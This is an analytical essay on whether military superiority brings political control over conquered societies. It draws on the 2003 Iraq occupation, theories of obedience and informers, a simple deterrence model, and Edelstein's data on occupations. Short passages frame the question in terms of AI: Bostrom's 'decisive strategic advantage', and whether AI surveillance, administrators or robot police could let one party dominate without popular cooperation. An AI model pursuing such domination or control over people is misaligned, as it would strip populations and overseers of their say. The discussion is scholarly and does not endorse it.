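# Whether military superiority translates into political control over other societies

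## From defeating an army to ruling a society

Military superiority is the ability to defeat an opponent's organised armed forces with acceptable losses. Political control is the ability to get a population and its institutions to do what the ruler wants, day after day. Conquerors have often had military superiority without political control, and historians, political scientists and soldiers disagree about when one leads to the other. The question arises for foreign occupiers, empires and governments fighting rebels at home. It has also entered debates about artificial intelligence, because some writers expect a large enough lead in AI to let its owner rule the world.

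### Iraq in 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq is a clear recent case of a military that could defeat an army but not rule the society it had conquered. Ground forces crossed the border from Kuwait on 20 March 2003. Some 125,000 coalition ground troops inside the country faced an Iraqi force that had numbered about 400,000 at the start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special*. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry records that by 14 April American troops were in Baghdad and Saddam Hussein's regime had fallen. President George W. Bush declared an end to major combat on 1 May.

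American officials disagreed before the war about how many troops the occupation of Iraq would need. On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Chief of Staff of the US Army, told a Senate committee that it would take "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". *A Huge Postwar Force Seen* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reported his reasons, which were that ethnic tensions would have to be contained and humanitarian aid managed. Two days later Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, said that the true number was unknowable, since nobody could tell how long the war would last or whether ethnic strife would follow, but he still called Shinseki's figure "far from the mark" (CNN, *Press Conference by Defense Secretary, President of Afghanistan*, 2003). He said that other countries had offered troops, and that he did not find it logical that keeping order should take as many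 soldiers as winning the war. RAND's history of the planning, *After Saddam* (2008), reports that the administration, in line with Rumsfeld's view, intended to cut the force to between 30,000 and 40,000 by the autumn.

Rumsfeld's reasoning holds only if fighting and occupying are the same sort of task. The number of soldiers needed to fight a war depends on the opposing army, while the number needed for an occupation depends on how many people live in the country and how many of them will cooperate. Brookings' *Shinseki vs. Wolfowitz*, an op-ed from the week after the testimony, based its estimate for Iraq on population. NATO had put more than 50,000 troops into Bosnia, a country of fewer than five million, and the same proportion in Iraq came to roughly 250,000. Ordinary policing alone, at three or four officers per 1,000 inhabitants, would take nearly 100,000.

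Events went badly for Rumsfeld's side of the argument. Iraqi police and soldiers had gone home during the fighting, and in their absence looters stripped public buildings and an insurgency grew. MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) reports that the war had killed almost 4,500 Americans, 179 British troops and more than 100,000 Iraqis by 2009, when British combat forces left. The US Army's history of the war concludes that Iran "appears to be the only victor", as quoted in Military Times' *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019). The Honolulu Advertiser reported that General John Abizaid, then head of the American command for the region, told the Senate in 2006 that Shinseki "was right". Rumsfeld conceded less. In the passage of his memoir quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *In his memoir, Donald Rumsfeld admits five mistakes, sort of*, he speaks of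 several thousand more troops in Baghdad, far fewer than several hundred thousand in the country.

Shinseki's number might not have worked. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) makes the best case for doubt. Most outside experts who gave a figure in early 2003 guessed about 100,000, close to what the United States deployed. Past occupations also gave no usable rule. After 1945 the Americans had 100 soldiers for every 1,000 Germans and five for every 1,000 Japanese, and both occupations succeeded. The German ratio would have required 2.6 million soldiers in Iraq. The United States also could not have sustained a very large force. An army of just over a million, counting reserves, could keep about 85,000 soldiers in combat units abroad indefinitely if it followed its own rotation rules.

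On this account, the planners' decisive mistake was to expect the Iraqi army and civil service to surrender and then go on working under new leadership. Instead the regime dissolved, and the occupation authority completed the collapse by disbanding the army and barring members of the ruling Ba'ath Party from the civil service. This seems the better explanation, though it hardly excuses Rumsfeld, whose low troop figure made sense only if the Iraqi state survived. Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues similarly write in *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, the Army history already quoted, that the invasion force could beat Iraq's decrepit army but could not "fill the void when the Iraqi state collapsed".

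### Five aims of a victor

"Victory" covers several things that a stronger side may want from a weaker one. The list below gives five of them, in rough order of difficulty.

1. *Destroying forces.* The victor must find the enemy's organised units and break them faster than the enemy can replace them. It needs nothing from the inhabitants except that they keep out of the way. The coalition managed this in 1991 and again in 2003. The ability stops short at fighters who take off their uniforms, and as The American Interest points out, more tanks and artillery would not have helped to find them.

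2. *Denying an activity.* The victor must be able to detect whatever it has forbidden and stop or punish it every time, for as long as the ban lasts. From 1991 to 2003 American and British aircraft enforced no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq. The U.S. Army's *On Point II*, an earlier official history, shows how little else this bought. Saddam massed troops near Kuwait in 1994, shot at the patrols and kept his grip on the country. Aircraft could police the sky, but a ban on secret weapons programmes needed inspectors on the ground. The inspectors left just before three days of American and British bombing in December 1998, and Iraq then kept them out for almost four years.

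3. *Extracting wealth.* The victor must know where the wealth is, keep the people who produce it at work, and bring away more than the operation costs. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, 50,000 German troops sat in six French departments until France had paid reparations. The troops did not have to collect the money, because a working French government did it for them. Many officials in the Bush administration likewise expected Iraq's oil to pay for its reconstruction, but by then no such government existed.

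4. *Securing obedience to orders.* People must pay the tax, hand in the rifle, observe the curfew. For that the victor has to get its orders to individuals, learn who has disobeyed, and reach those people with a punishment or a reward. This is work for police officers, clerks, judges and informers, most of whom have to know the language and the neighbourhood. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq from May 2003 to June 2004, had all the legal powers of an occupier. RAND found that it had half its authorised staff, many of them without experience of government, and almost no presence outside Baghdad.

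5. *Governing so that order lasts without constant force.* Courts, ministries and police must go on working when the soldiers are somewhere else, and the people who lose a dispute or an election must usually put up with the result. The victor has to build such institutions or take over existing ones, and then find people who will run them on its terms after the garrison shrinks.

The order is only rough, since holding a fenced oilfield may be easier than finding a hidden laboratory. The victor depends more on the people it has beaten as the list goes on. Destroying an army requires no cooperation from them, extraction requires their labour, and lasting government requires many of them to enforce the rules on the rest. Better weapons help directly with destruction and often with denial, but most of the disagreement is over whether they help with obedience.

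Statesmen have recognized that ruling a society is different from defeating its army. When the coalition stopped short of Baghdad in 1991, Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, explained why in remarks reprinted in *On Point II*. He asked whether a new government would be Kurdish, Shia or Sunni, how many troops would have to stay to prop it up, and how many casualties they would take. The coalition had already beaten the Iraqi army, and his doubts were nearly all about ruling the country. Twelve years later, Cheney was Vice President when the United States invaded Iraq and took Baghdad.

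### Forms of outside rule

An outside power that wants more than destruction can rule in several ways. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) provides the standard distinctions. *Occupation* is temporary control of a territory by a state that claims no right to permanent sovereignty over it, as in the American and British administration of Iraq. The article finds that occupations have failed more often than they have succeeded. *Annexation* permanently makes a territory part of the annexing state, as when Alsace-Lorraine became part of Germany in 1871. A *colony*, such as the Dutch East Indies, is a territory that the outside power governs as a possession, separate from its homeland, with no settled intention of leaving.

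Two more terms describe who does the daily work of governing. Under *indirect rule*, the outside power holds formal authority but leaves ordinary government to local intermediaries, members of the ruled society who administer, police or inform on its behalf. Britain governed northern Nigeria this way, through local emirs. A *client regime* is formally independent but depends on an outside power and follows its wishes on the matters that power cares about. East Germany was a client regime of the Soviet Union.

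Real cases do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Edelstein counts the American presence in the Philippines after 1898 as an occupation, though he grants that others would call it colonialism. He leaves out the French mandates in Syria and Lebanon because France behaved as if it meant to stay, whatever it promised. He classifies cases by what the occupier intended at the outset, which historians must infer from documents and conduct. People under occupation may not believe the occupier's stated intention, and what they believe affects whether they resist.

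### Compliance and legitimacy

*Compliance* is doing what the ruler demands for any reason, including fear. *Legitimacy* is the belief among the ruled that the ruler has a right to be obeyed. *Military Power and State Formation in Modern Iraq* cites the sociologist Max Weber, who made legitimacy part of his definition of the state. He defined the state as the body that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory.

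People can obey a ruler they consider illegitimate. Large numbers of Iraqi Shia and Kurds rose against Saddam Hussein in 1991, which is good evidence that they did not think he had a right to rule them. His army crushed the revolts, and he stayed in power for twelve more years. He feared another uprising more than an American invasion, according to the interviews with former Iraqi leaders that The American Interest cites, and he built up his internal controls accordingly. Many Iraqis stopped obeying when those controls disappeared in April 2003.

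In 1945, Emperor Hirohito told his subjects to endure defeat, and they largely cooperated with the occupiers. No Iraqi leader could have made such an appeal effectively. The comparison is imperfect because Japan was also in ruins, which may partly explain the cooperation. Still, it suggests that an occupier can gain legitimacy by working through an existing authority that the population already accepts.

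Creating a new political authority is harder than using an existing one. In *Conquest*, Winter reads the sixteenth-century writer Niccolò Machiavelli as arguing that a successful conqueror must win the war and then lay the foundations of a political authority. A hereditary prince starts with affection that the conqueror lacks, so the conqueror needs a substitute, which may be love, fear or the appearance of an ancient right. The coalition in Iraq tried to build authority through elections. Rayburn and colleagues recount that its commanders assumed elected governments would be legitimate and would draw support away from the insurgents. Most Sunnis boycotted the first vote, and later regarded the government's forces as illegitimate because those forces took part in sectarian killing. War on the Rocks adds that the elections took place under foreign occupation, which also hurt their legitimacy.

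It is hard to tell from outside whether people obey a ruler out of fear or because they consider the ruler legitimate. An observer can see whether people pay their taxes but not why, and frightened people have reason to profess loyalty. Often their motive becomes clear only when the threat weakens. A threat that everyone believes seldom has to be carried out, so a ruler without any legitimacy may govern for decades with little open violence. A large part of the question about AI is whether it could make such a threat easier to maintain and more reliable.

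The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Some people argue that the first state, company or AI system to get far enough ahead in advanced AI would have such a lead. A lead that was only enough to destroy armies would not meet this definition, because domination also requires that billions of people obey, or that the dominant party does not need them. The step from military superiority to political control needs little defence if the first has usually brought the second. Otherwise, anyone who makes this argument has to show what AI would change.

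### Kinds of evidence

Theories of power explain why rulers might need the cooperation of the ruled and where that need should be weakest, but not how often rulers get that cooperation. Counts of occupations and of counterinsurgencies (wars against armed movements that hide among the population) give rates of success and failure, but these rates depend heavily on which cases the author includes. Edelstein, for instance, excludes German-held France in the Second World War, because Germany meant to keep it, and Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe, because no clear date marks the end of Soviet control. These are two of the cases in which the outside power was most ruthless, so a reader who wants to know what ruthlessness can achieve has to look for them elsewhere.

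Natural experiments, in which something close to chance decided which villages an air force bombed or which districts received aid, come closest to showing cause and effect. But each covers one measure in one war, usually over months. The history of empires and wartime occupiers covers generations and shows who governed and what resources that took, but empires differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. Client regimes test whether a power can get what it wants without governing at all. The systems of control in Xinjiang, the West Bank, Chechnya and Russian-occupied Ukraine show what surveillance and a large police force can do with present technology. Outsiders can observe these systems only partly, and none has lasted long enough to show whether it would survive if the state behind it weakened. There is no record of AI administrators and robot police working at the scale of a whole society,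 so claims about them rest on what current systems can do and which older obstacles those abilities would remove.

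## Theories of why rulers need the cooperation of the ruled

Theorists have given several reasons why a ruler with an unbeatable army might still depend on the people he has defeated. They argue that he needs the population to obey, civilians to name his opponents, and local officials to carry out his orders, and that national feeling can lead people to resist him. Other writers reply that a harsh enough ruler can govern without anyone's consent.

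### Power as obedience

Étienne de La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student in the early 1550s, is an early statement of the view that power consists of obedience. He asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". Since the tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, La Boétie argued, his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. If they all stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone using force against him.

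Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that because "Force is always on the side of the governed", rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant the belief that the government is useful, the belief that it has a right to its power, and beliefs about who has a right to property. He did not think fear could be the foundation of government, because a tyrant's own strength is limited and he is frightening only if other people already obey him.

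The American scholar Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory of nonviolent resistance, mainly in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). His argument, as Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, sets it out, has four steps:

1. Rulers have no power of their own. They draw it from authority, helpers, skills, material resources, the ability to punish, and habits and beliefs that favour obedience.
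2. All of these sources depend on the cooperation of the subjects.
3. People obey out of habit, fear, duty, self-interest and other motives, but they can stop.
4. A ruler therefore loses power when enough subjects actively refuse to cooperate. Private grumbling has no such effect.

Bartkowski (2013), in *Recovering Nonviolent History*, applies the argument to foreign rule and quotes Gandhi: "even the most powerful cannot rule without the co-operation of the ruled". He grants that mainly nonviolent struggles for self-rule have been uncommon, making up, by his criteria, only 21 of the 106 mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in the main database on the subject.

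McGuinness (1993) notes in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that Sharp counts obedience under terror as consent. This protects his third step but makes it nearly empty, since any ruler whom people obey then has their consent by definition. The second step, however, could be false. A ruler needs somebody's cooperation, but he may not need it from the people he rules. He may need only enough enforcers to control everyone else, and he may be able to bring them in from outside.

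Hume and La Boétie both recognized that a ruler can control most people through the cooperation of a smaller group. Hume granted that a sultan of Egypt could drive his "harmless subjects" like animals, provided that he led his mamluks by their opinion. The mamluks were slave soldiers, mostly bought abroad, so Hume's own example is of outsiders holding down a society. La Boétie described a pyramid, with half a dozen men close to the tyrant, six hundred who profit under them, and six thousand more who get provinces or finances to run. He also thought it sad but unsurprising that a nation submits when the "fortune of war" forces it to serve a clique, as Athens served the Thirty Tyrants. This exception makes his argument harder to use against conquerors.

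Lipsitz and Kritzer (1975) describe two situations in which a conqueror could manage without the consent of the conquered. He may want only land or minerals in a sparsely populated country, and kill or expel the inhabitants. Or he may bring enough of his own people to outnumber the inhabitants. McGuinness points out that in both situations the conqueror still needs his own subjects to cooperate, but the conquered cannot stop him by withholding their consent.

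A 1953 strike at the Soviet labour camps of Vorkuta shows how much the choice of enforcers can matter. According to Summy (1994), in an essay reprinted in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence* (1996), the prisoners won the sympathy of their Russian guards, who slipped in supplies and spread leaflets between the camps. Soldiers from the Asian republics who spoke no Russian then replaced the guards, and the strike eventually collapsed. The change of guards only partly explains the outcome, since food and fuel had also run short and the prisoners did win some of their demands.

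Summy argues that people have little leverage over a ruler who wants nothing from them. They may still influence him through people he does depend on, which the peace researcher Johan Galtung called "the great chain of nonviolence". Summy's example is the Vietnamese communists, who had no leverage over the American government but found allies among American voters, soldiers and draft resisters. They were also fighting with a large army, so the example supports his argument less than he suggests.

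Even where the ruler does need his subjects, they may find it hard to act together. Martin observes that workers are divided by pay, skill, gender and ethnicity, and that a regime can tie some of them to itself by granting favours or making them accomplices in repression. Nearly everyone in a bureaucracy is both a superior and a subordinate, so its members can't easily be divided into rulers and subjects. Resistance also depends on technology, since a community that can feed itself and communicate by telephone or short-wave radio can hold out longer than one that depends on central suppliers.

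Sharp's claim holds only in a narrower form. A ruler needs the cooperation of the people who do the work he wants done, including enforcement. An occupier who wants coal, for example, needs miners, and shooting those who refuse to work does not produce any.

### Who knows the names

Soldiers from outside may be reliable, but they do not know whom to arrest. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls this the identification problem and gives figures for its size. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service was spending 44 percent of its budget on the Irish Republican Army, which had about 600 fighters. Insurgents are very vulnerable once somebody names them. Between 1942 and 1944 the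 French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action.

Civilians often know who the insurgents are. Kalyvas argues that whether they will tell depends less on whom they like than on who can protect or punish them. He therefore studies support as behaviour, without assuming what most people feel. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a rice farmer could act outraged at a communist rally at midnight, then send his children to the government's new school in the morning and vote. The local Vietcong claimed the active support of 90 percent of the villagers, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted in the government's election.

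Kalyvas's theory links control of territory to the kind of violence that each side uses:

- Violence deters people from helping the enemy only if it is *selective*, meaning that it falls on individuals for what they have done.
- Selective violence requires names, and civilians are the main source of them.
- Civilians give names to a side that controls the area well enough to protect them from revenge.
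- A side with little control gets few names, and tends to use *indiscriminate* violence, which falls on people for where they live or what group they belong to. The victims then look to its rival for protection, if the rival can offer any.

Kalyvas argues that control comes first and collaboration follows, so an occupier cannot gain control simply by winning people over. He expects selective violence to be most common where one side is dominant but still has a rival. Where control is complete, there are few enemies left to denounce, and where it is evenly split, informers are too frightened to talk. He first tested the theory on the Greek Civil War. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) adds a test using American military data on Vietnamese hamlets. The Vietcong used selective violence most in hamlets that they mostly but not fully controlled, while their opponents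 bombed and shelled most heavily where Vietcong control was total.

The same article reports results that fit less well. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries could pick out individuals in neighbourhoods that guerrillas largely controlled, because they got their intelligence mainly from guerrilla defectors. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel used selective violence more in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas under its own incomplete control. They attribute this to Israel's huge advantage in power and the split between Fatah and Hamas. In Vietnam, Rex Douglass found that the government got information even from contested and rebel areas. He suggests that a credible threat of random attack may have led civilians to talk.

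Kalyvas accepts that a side with overwhelming resources can get useful information through interrogation, defectors and threats of collective punishment, so superior force can provide some of the knowledge that control requires. But finding militants is a much smaller task than getting a whole district to pay taxes and obey the courts.

### Local officials as agents

For that larger task an occupier usually works through local politicians and officials. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, analyses this as a principal-agent relationship, in which the occupier (the principal) relies on local elites (the agents) whose interests differ from its own. The elites want to stay in office, and obeying the occupier can reduce their support at home, so they have reason to delay, do half of what they promised, or wait for the foreigners to leave.

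France in 1815 shows why a friendly government may not be enough. Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain put Louis XVIII back on the throne, which he wanted. They still occupied northern France for three years because they doubted that he and his ministers would carry out a peace treaty much more expensive for France than the previous one. Marcum counts the occupation as a success. He adds that two common explanations for such successes do not fit, since no outside enemy united the two sides and the occupying army did not use coercive strategies.

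Marcum's own explanation is that occupiers use a strategy he calls *dictating*, which limits the elite's options to accepting the occupier's terms or refusing them. Strong opponents reveal themselves by refusing, while people who mind the terms less give in. He sees dictating in the American occupation of Japan, where politicians resisted constitutional change, economic stabilisation and rearmament, and the Americans used their power to make them comply. He also tests the argument statistically on 137 occupations.

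An occupier can credibly dictate to local intermediaries only if it can replace those who refuse or govern without them. Dictating may also weaken the intermediaries' influence. A mayor is useful to an occupier because his neighbours listen to him, and they may stop once he has enforced enough foreign orders. The historian Ronald Robinson put bargains with such intermediaries at the centre of his theory of how European empires worked.

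### Nationalism

Nationalism makes each of these problems worse for a foreign ruler. People who think of themselves as a nation may resent and resist a tax or a curfew more when foreigners impose it than when a home-grown dictator does. Nationalism also gives strangers a common cause, and gives neighbours a reason to treat an informer or a cooperative mayor as a traitor.

The size of the effect is hard to measure, partly because resistance itself produces national feeling. Bartkowski argues that people under foreign rule built a shared identity through religious ceremonies, schools, labour organisations and other activities outside the ruler's full control. A historian who finds strong nationalism at the end of an occupation therefore cannot assume it was there at the beginning.

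People who dislike foreign rule do not necessarily sympathize with those who fight it. Kalyvas cites letters opened in the Montpellier region in December 1943 by the authorities of Vichy France, which collaborated with Germany. Of the 4,352 letters that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Writers who suspected a censor would read their letters had reason to sound hostile, so the true balance was probably less lopsided. Kalyvas also notes that armies in many ethnic civil wars successfully recruit from the rival ethnic group.

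### A small model of deterrence

A simple calculation connects these theories. A resident gains *g* from resisting, whether in money, status or a clear conscience. The ruler punishes him with probability *p* if he resists and with probability *q* if he does not, and the punishment costs him *c*. Resisting is then worth *g* − *pc* to him, and staying quiet is worth −*qc*. He resists when

*g* > (*p* − *q*)*c*

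His gain must exceed the threshold on the right-hand side. If *c* is 100 and *p* is 0.3, the threshold is 25 when the ruler seldom punishes bystanders (*q* = 0.05) and 5 when he punishes them often (*q* = 0.25).

In a village of 1,000 people with 100 resisters, a careful ruler might punish 30 resisters and 45 bystanders, while a careless one punishes 30 resisters and 225 bystanders. The careless ruler uses more than three times as much violence but gets a fifth of the deterrent effect, because staying quiet is only slightly safer than resisting. To get the threshold back to 25 through harsher punishment, he would have to raise the penalty, *c*, from 100 to 500. If bystanders were as likely to be punished as resisters (*q* = *p*), no penalty would deter anyone.

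Surveillance improves deterrence only if it widens the gap between *p*, the chance that a resister is punished, and *q*, the chance that an innocent person is. A system that raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 but flags so many innocent people that *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.25 leaves the threshold at 25. Raising *p* to 0.8 and cutting *q* to 0.01 would lift it to 79. The police must also be able to reach the people they identify. If cameras and informers identify 90 percent of resisters but the police can reach only a third of those, *p* is still 0.3. Residents act on the risks they believe they face, so even an accurate system won't deter them if they don't know about it.

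The same reasoning applies to local officials. If an occupier cannot tell mayors who are withholding effort from those whose districts are impossible to manage, it will punish both, and neither will have much reason to try.

In this model, nationalism raises *g*, a person's gain from resisting, when the rulers are foreign. Suppose that *g* is spread evenly between 0 and 30 across the population, and that people resist if it exceeds 25. One person in six then resists. If foreign rule adds 10 to everyone's gain, half of them do.

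Among other simplifications, the model holds *g* fixed when the ruler becomes more violent, but a man whose brother was killed in a reprisal may want revenge. Indiscriminate violence can therefore raise the gain from resisting while it lowers the threshold.

It also leaves out the protection that insurgents can offer. A recruit in the hills may be safer than the neighbours he left behind, so that *p* is lower than *q* and joining makes sense even for someone who does not care about the cause. Insurgents can also punish residents who stay quiet. If they do so with probability 0.2, and the punishment is the same loss of 100, the threshold falls from 25 to 5. This is one reason Kalyvas expects people to cooperate with whoever controls their village.

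Each resident's decision also depends on how many others they expect to resist. If the police can make only 30 arrests, the risk of arrest, *p*, is 0.3 when 100 people resist and 0.03 when 1,000 do. A revolt is therefore safer to join when everyone expects it to be large. An unpopular ruler may survive for years by keeping people from learning what others think, and then fall quickly when they find out.

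Some people will leave. At *q* = 0.25, staying quiet carries an expected loss of 25, so anyone who would lose less by leaving has reason to go. The ruler then faces fewer potential resisters, but also has fewer workers and taxpayers.

### The case for coercion

The opposing theory is that enough coercion makes legitimacy unnecessary. Its supporters can accept the model but draw a different conclusion. A ruler can push *p* close to 1 and make the punishment severe. He can destroy any rival who might protect his subjects, close the borders, and jail anyone who could organise a revolt. His subjects may hate him, but they have no better option than to obey.

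The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Kalyvas cites, argues that people have a political choice only once an organised force challenges the ruler. In his view, explaining a regime's collapse by its loss of legitimacy is either tautological or false. People with no alternative often collaborate whatever they think of the regime.

Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence to backfire when a rival can offer protection. This condition helps the coercion theorists, because his argument does not apply to a ruler who has eliminated every rival. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* reports that some researchers think such violence can force civilians to comply or separate them from rebels, while many studies find that it harms the side that uses it. No theory had explained when the benefits would outweigh the harm. Jacqueline Hazelton, who compares counterinsurgency wars, argues that brute force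 plays a large part in government victories.

Coercion on this scale still requires loyal enforcers and good information. The theory therefore contradicts Sharp more than it contradicts Hume, who claimed only that a ruler needs the guards on his side.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power as obedience | Control fails when subjects refuse to cooperate in large numbers, especially where the ruler needs their labour | Rulers who outlast mass refusal by importing enforcers and workers |
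| Information | Better control of territory brings more informers and more selective violence; indiscriminate violence backfires where a rival can protect people | Occupiers who reliably identify opponents without local help; indiscriminate violence that reduces resistance despite a nearby rival |
| Principal and agent | Occupiers get their way more often when their demands cost local elites little, or when they leave those elites no room to bargain | Elites who carry out costly demands without pressure; dictated terms that fare no better than negotiated ones |
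| Nationalism | Foreign rule meets more resistance than equally harsh domestic rule, above all where national feeling is older than the conquest | Strongly national populations that submit as readily as others |
| Coercion | Obedience rises with the reach and severity of punishment, even under a hated ruler, and lasts as long as the enforcers do | Sustained resistance to a ruthless ruler with good information, loyal enforcers and no armed rival |

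Several of these theories can be right at once, so many cases fit more than one. For example, both Kalyvas and the coercion theorists can explain why resistance collapses quickly under a harsh and well-informed occupier. A better test is the case of a hated ruler who needs the population's labour and has no armed rival nearby. Sharp's followers would expect organised refusal to bring him down eventually, while coercion theorists would expect him to stay. Neither theory predicts the resources he would need to stay, which could exceed anything he gets from the territory.

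## What counts of military occupations show

An occupier can keep control of a country and still end up worse off if ruling it takes more resources than the country is worth, so Edelstein weighs what each occupier achieved against the resources it used. He rates 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, seven as mainly successes, four as mixed and thirteen as mainly failures. He leaves out Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq because those occupations were unfinished in 2004. Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza had not ended either, but he includes it as a failure.

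### Success measured against cost

For each case, Edelstein lists the occupier's goals, gains and shortfalls, then judges the overall result. He uses the length of the occupation and the number of troops as rough measures of the burden on the occupier, and also considers lives lost, other interests neglected and rivalries with third countries. His main test is whether the occupier's interests stayed secure long after its troops left. Democracy counts only if the occupier wanted it, and an occupier that lowers its aims gets some credit for meeting the lower ones.

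This standard does not measure political control. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and had announced nearly 120 times by 1907 that it intended to leave, but it stayed until 1954. It protected the Suez Canal throughout and tightened its control when a more nationalist ruler came to the throne in 1892. Edelstein scores the occupation as a failure because it was long and costly and fed Egyptian nationalism, while the historian Niall Ferguson considers it a success.

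The American occupation of Haiti from 1915 to 1934 is also on the list of failures, although the marines could decide an election there. Smedley Butler, a marine officer, described how they did it in 1918. They found 400 people who would vote for the right candidate, announced the polls five minutes in advance and closed them about two hours later. Britain and the United States both secured a good deal of obedience for many years, so thirteen failures in 24 is not the share of occupiers that lost control.

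The scoring also involves a lot of judgement. The United States held the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa, for 27 years. Edelstein calls that occupation lengthy and costly but a success. He also describes the occupations of Egypt and the Philippines as lengthy and costly, but counts them as failures. He believes that changing a few marginal cases would not alter his conclusions. Counting Egypt and the Philippines as successes would give nine successes and eleven failures, so failures would no longer be a majority of all cases.

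The pattern over time would hold despite such changes. Eight of the 24 occupations began between 1943 and 1945. Six of those succeeded, one was mixed and one failed. Of the other sixteen, only the allied occupation of France after Napoleon succeeded. Three were mixed and twelve failed.

The article also distinguishes *security occupations*, which try only to stop a country from becoming a threat, from *comprehensive occupations*, which also rebuild its politics and economy. One of the seven security occupations succeeded, compared with six of the seventeen comprehensive ones, and Edelstein cautiously suggests that more ambitious occupations may do better. But all six comprehensive successes date from the 1940s, and none of the nine comprehensive occupations from other decades succeeded, so the figures give little reason to think that ambition itself helped.

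### Three conditions for success

According to Edelstein, an occupation needs years to achieve anything, but the longer it lasts, the more the population resents it and the more the occupier's own citizens want to bring the troops home. He argues that three conditions give the occupier more time: the population sees a need for help, usually because war has wrecked the country; occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy; and the occupier makes a believable promise to leave. The table gives his results for the 24 cases.

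| Condition | Rating | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population sees a need for help | Yes | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| | Partly | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| | No | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Threat to the territory | Shared outside enemy | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| | Internal division | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| | Neither | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Promise to leave | Credible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | Partly credible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | Not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

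It is difficult to make a promise to leave believable. An occupier in firm control loses little by missing a withdrawal deadline, so people have no reason to trust one. If they do trust it, the occupier's opponents can wait for the occupier to go. A better method is to hand back power in stages for as long as the population cooperates, as the Allies did in Italy from 1943. Bringing in other countries helps somewhat. Of nine multilateral occupations, four succeeded, two were mixed and three failed. Edelstein finds no clear advantage in ruling through local officials. The Americans did so in Japan but governed their zone of Germany directly, and both occupations succeeded.

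The shared enemy has the strongest association with success. If seven successes were distributed at random among 24 unrelated cases, six or more would fall among the seven cases with a shared enemy only about once in 2,900 tries. However, all seven shared-enemy cases came out of the Second World War, and the United States was an occupier in six of them, so they are closer to a single test than to seven independent ones.

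Knowing how an occupation ended may also have influenced its ratings. Edelstein acknowledges that the three conditions are effects of success as well as causes, because an occupation that goes well comes to seem necessary and its promises sincere. For South Korea he recorded a shared enemy because many politicians agreed with Washington about the Soviet danger, although the public was more sceptical. He made one real forecast, in 2004, writing that Iraq was heading for failure on all three conditions. He was right, but the insurgency was already more than a year old when he wrote.

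### Why Germany and Japan are poor guides

People who favour ambitious occupations often point to West Germany and Japan after 1945. Both countries met all or nearly all of Edelstein's conditions, and they had other advantages that few occupied countries have. War had ruined them and discredited their governments, but they still had the skills of modern industrial states. Japan paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid. During the war, the United States had also opened schools at its universities to teach future administrators both countries' languages and history.

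In Japan the Americans kept the emperor and most of the existing bureaucracy. *Men, Blood, and Victory*, Kobayashi's comparison of six American occupations, reports that General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, warned Washington against trying Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal, saying he would need at least a million troops if it did. Hirohito was never tried. MacArthur began with about 450,000 troops, had 192,000 by August 1946, and lost none in combat.

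Fear of the Soviet Union explains only part of this. The Japanese cooperated from the first weeks, when many liberals and leftists saw the Americans as liberators. Around 1947 Washington began to treat Japan mainly in terms of the Cold War, and by Edelstein's own account the Japanese then grew more disillusioned. The Soviet threat therefore better explains why Japan stayed an American ally than why people obeyed in 1945. In Germany the threat's effect varied with distance from Soviet forces. John McCloy, who headed the American administration from 1949, recalled that in Berlin, surrounded by Soviet-held territory, "we could do no wrong", while Germans in the American zone were more willing to criticise.

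Two other American occupations help separate the causes. In 1945 the United States also occupied southern Korea, which the war had hardly damaged. Koreans had just escaped decades of Japanese rule and wanted independence at once, and many resisted the occupation. After the First World War, American troops in the Rhineland expected hatred from the Germans and found almost none. Despite this compliance, the occupation failed to give the victors what they wanted, because the occupying powers disagreed about its purpose, left early and did not prevent Germany from becoming a threat again.

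### Larger counts and the choice of cases

Marcum's dataset covers 137 occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003, more than five times as many as Edelstein's. It includes cases that Edelstein's lacks, such as Chile's occupation of Peru from 1881 to 1883. Marcum also asks a question closer to political control, which is whether occupiers got defeated elites to accept their terms.

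He tests whether dictating those terms makes success more likely, controlling for how much the elites would lose under them and for other features of each case. An association would not prove that dictating terms causes success, because occupiers probably dictate most readily when they have plenty of troops and care a great deal about the result, and either of those could produce success by itself.

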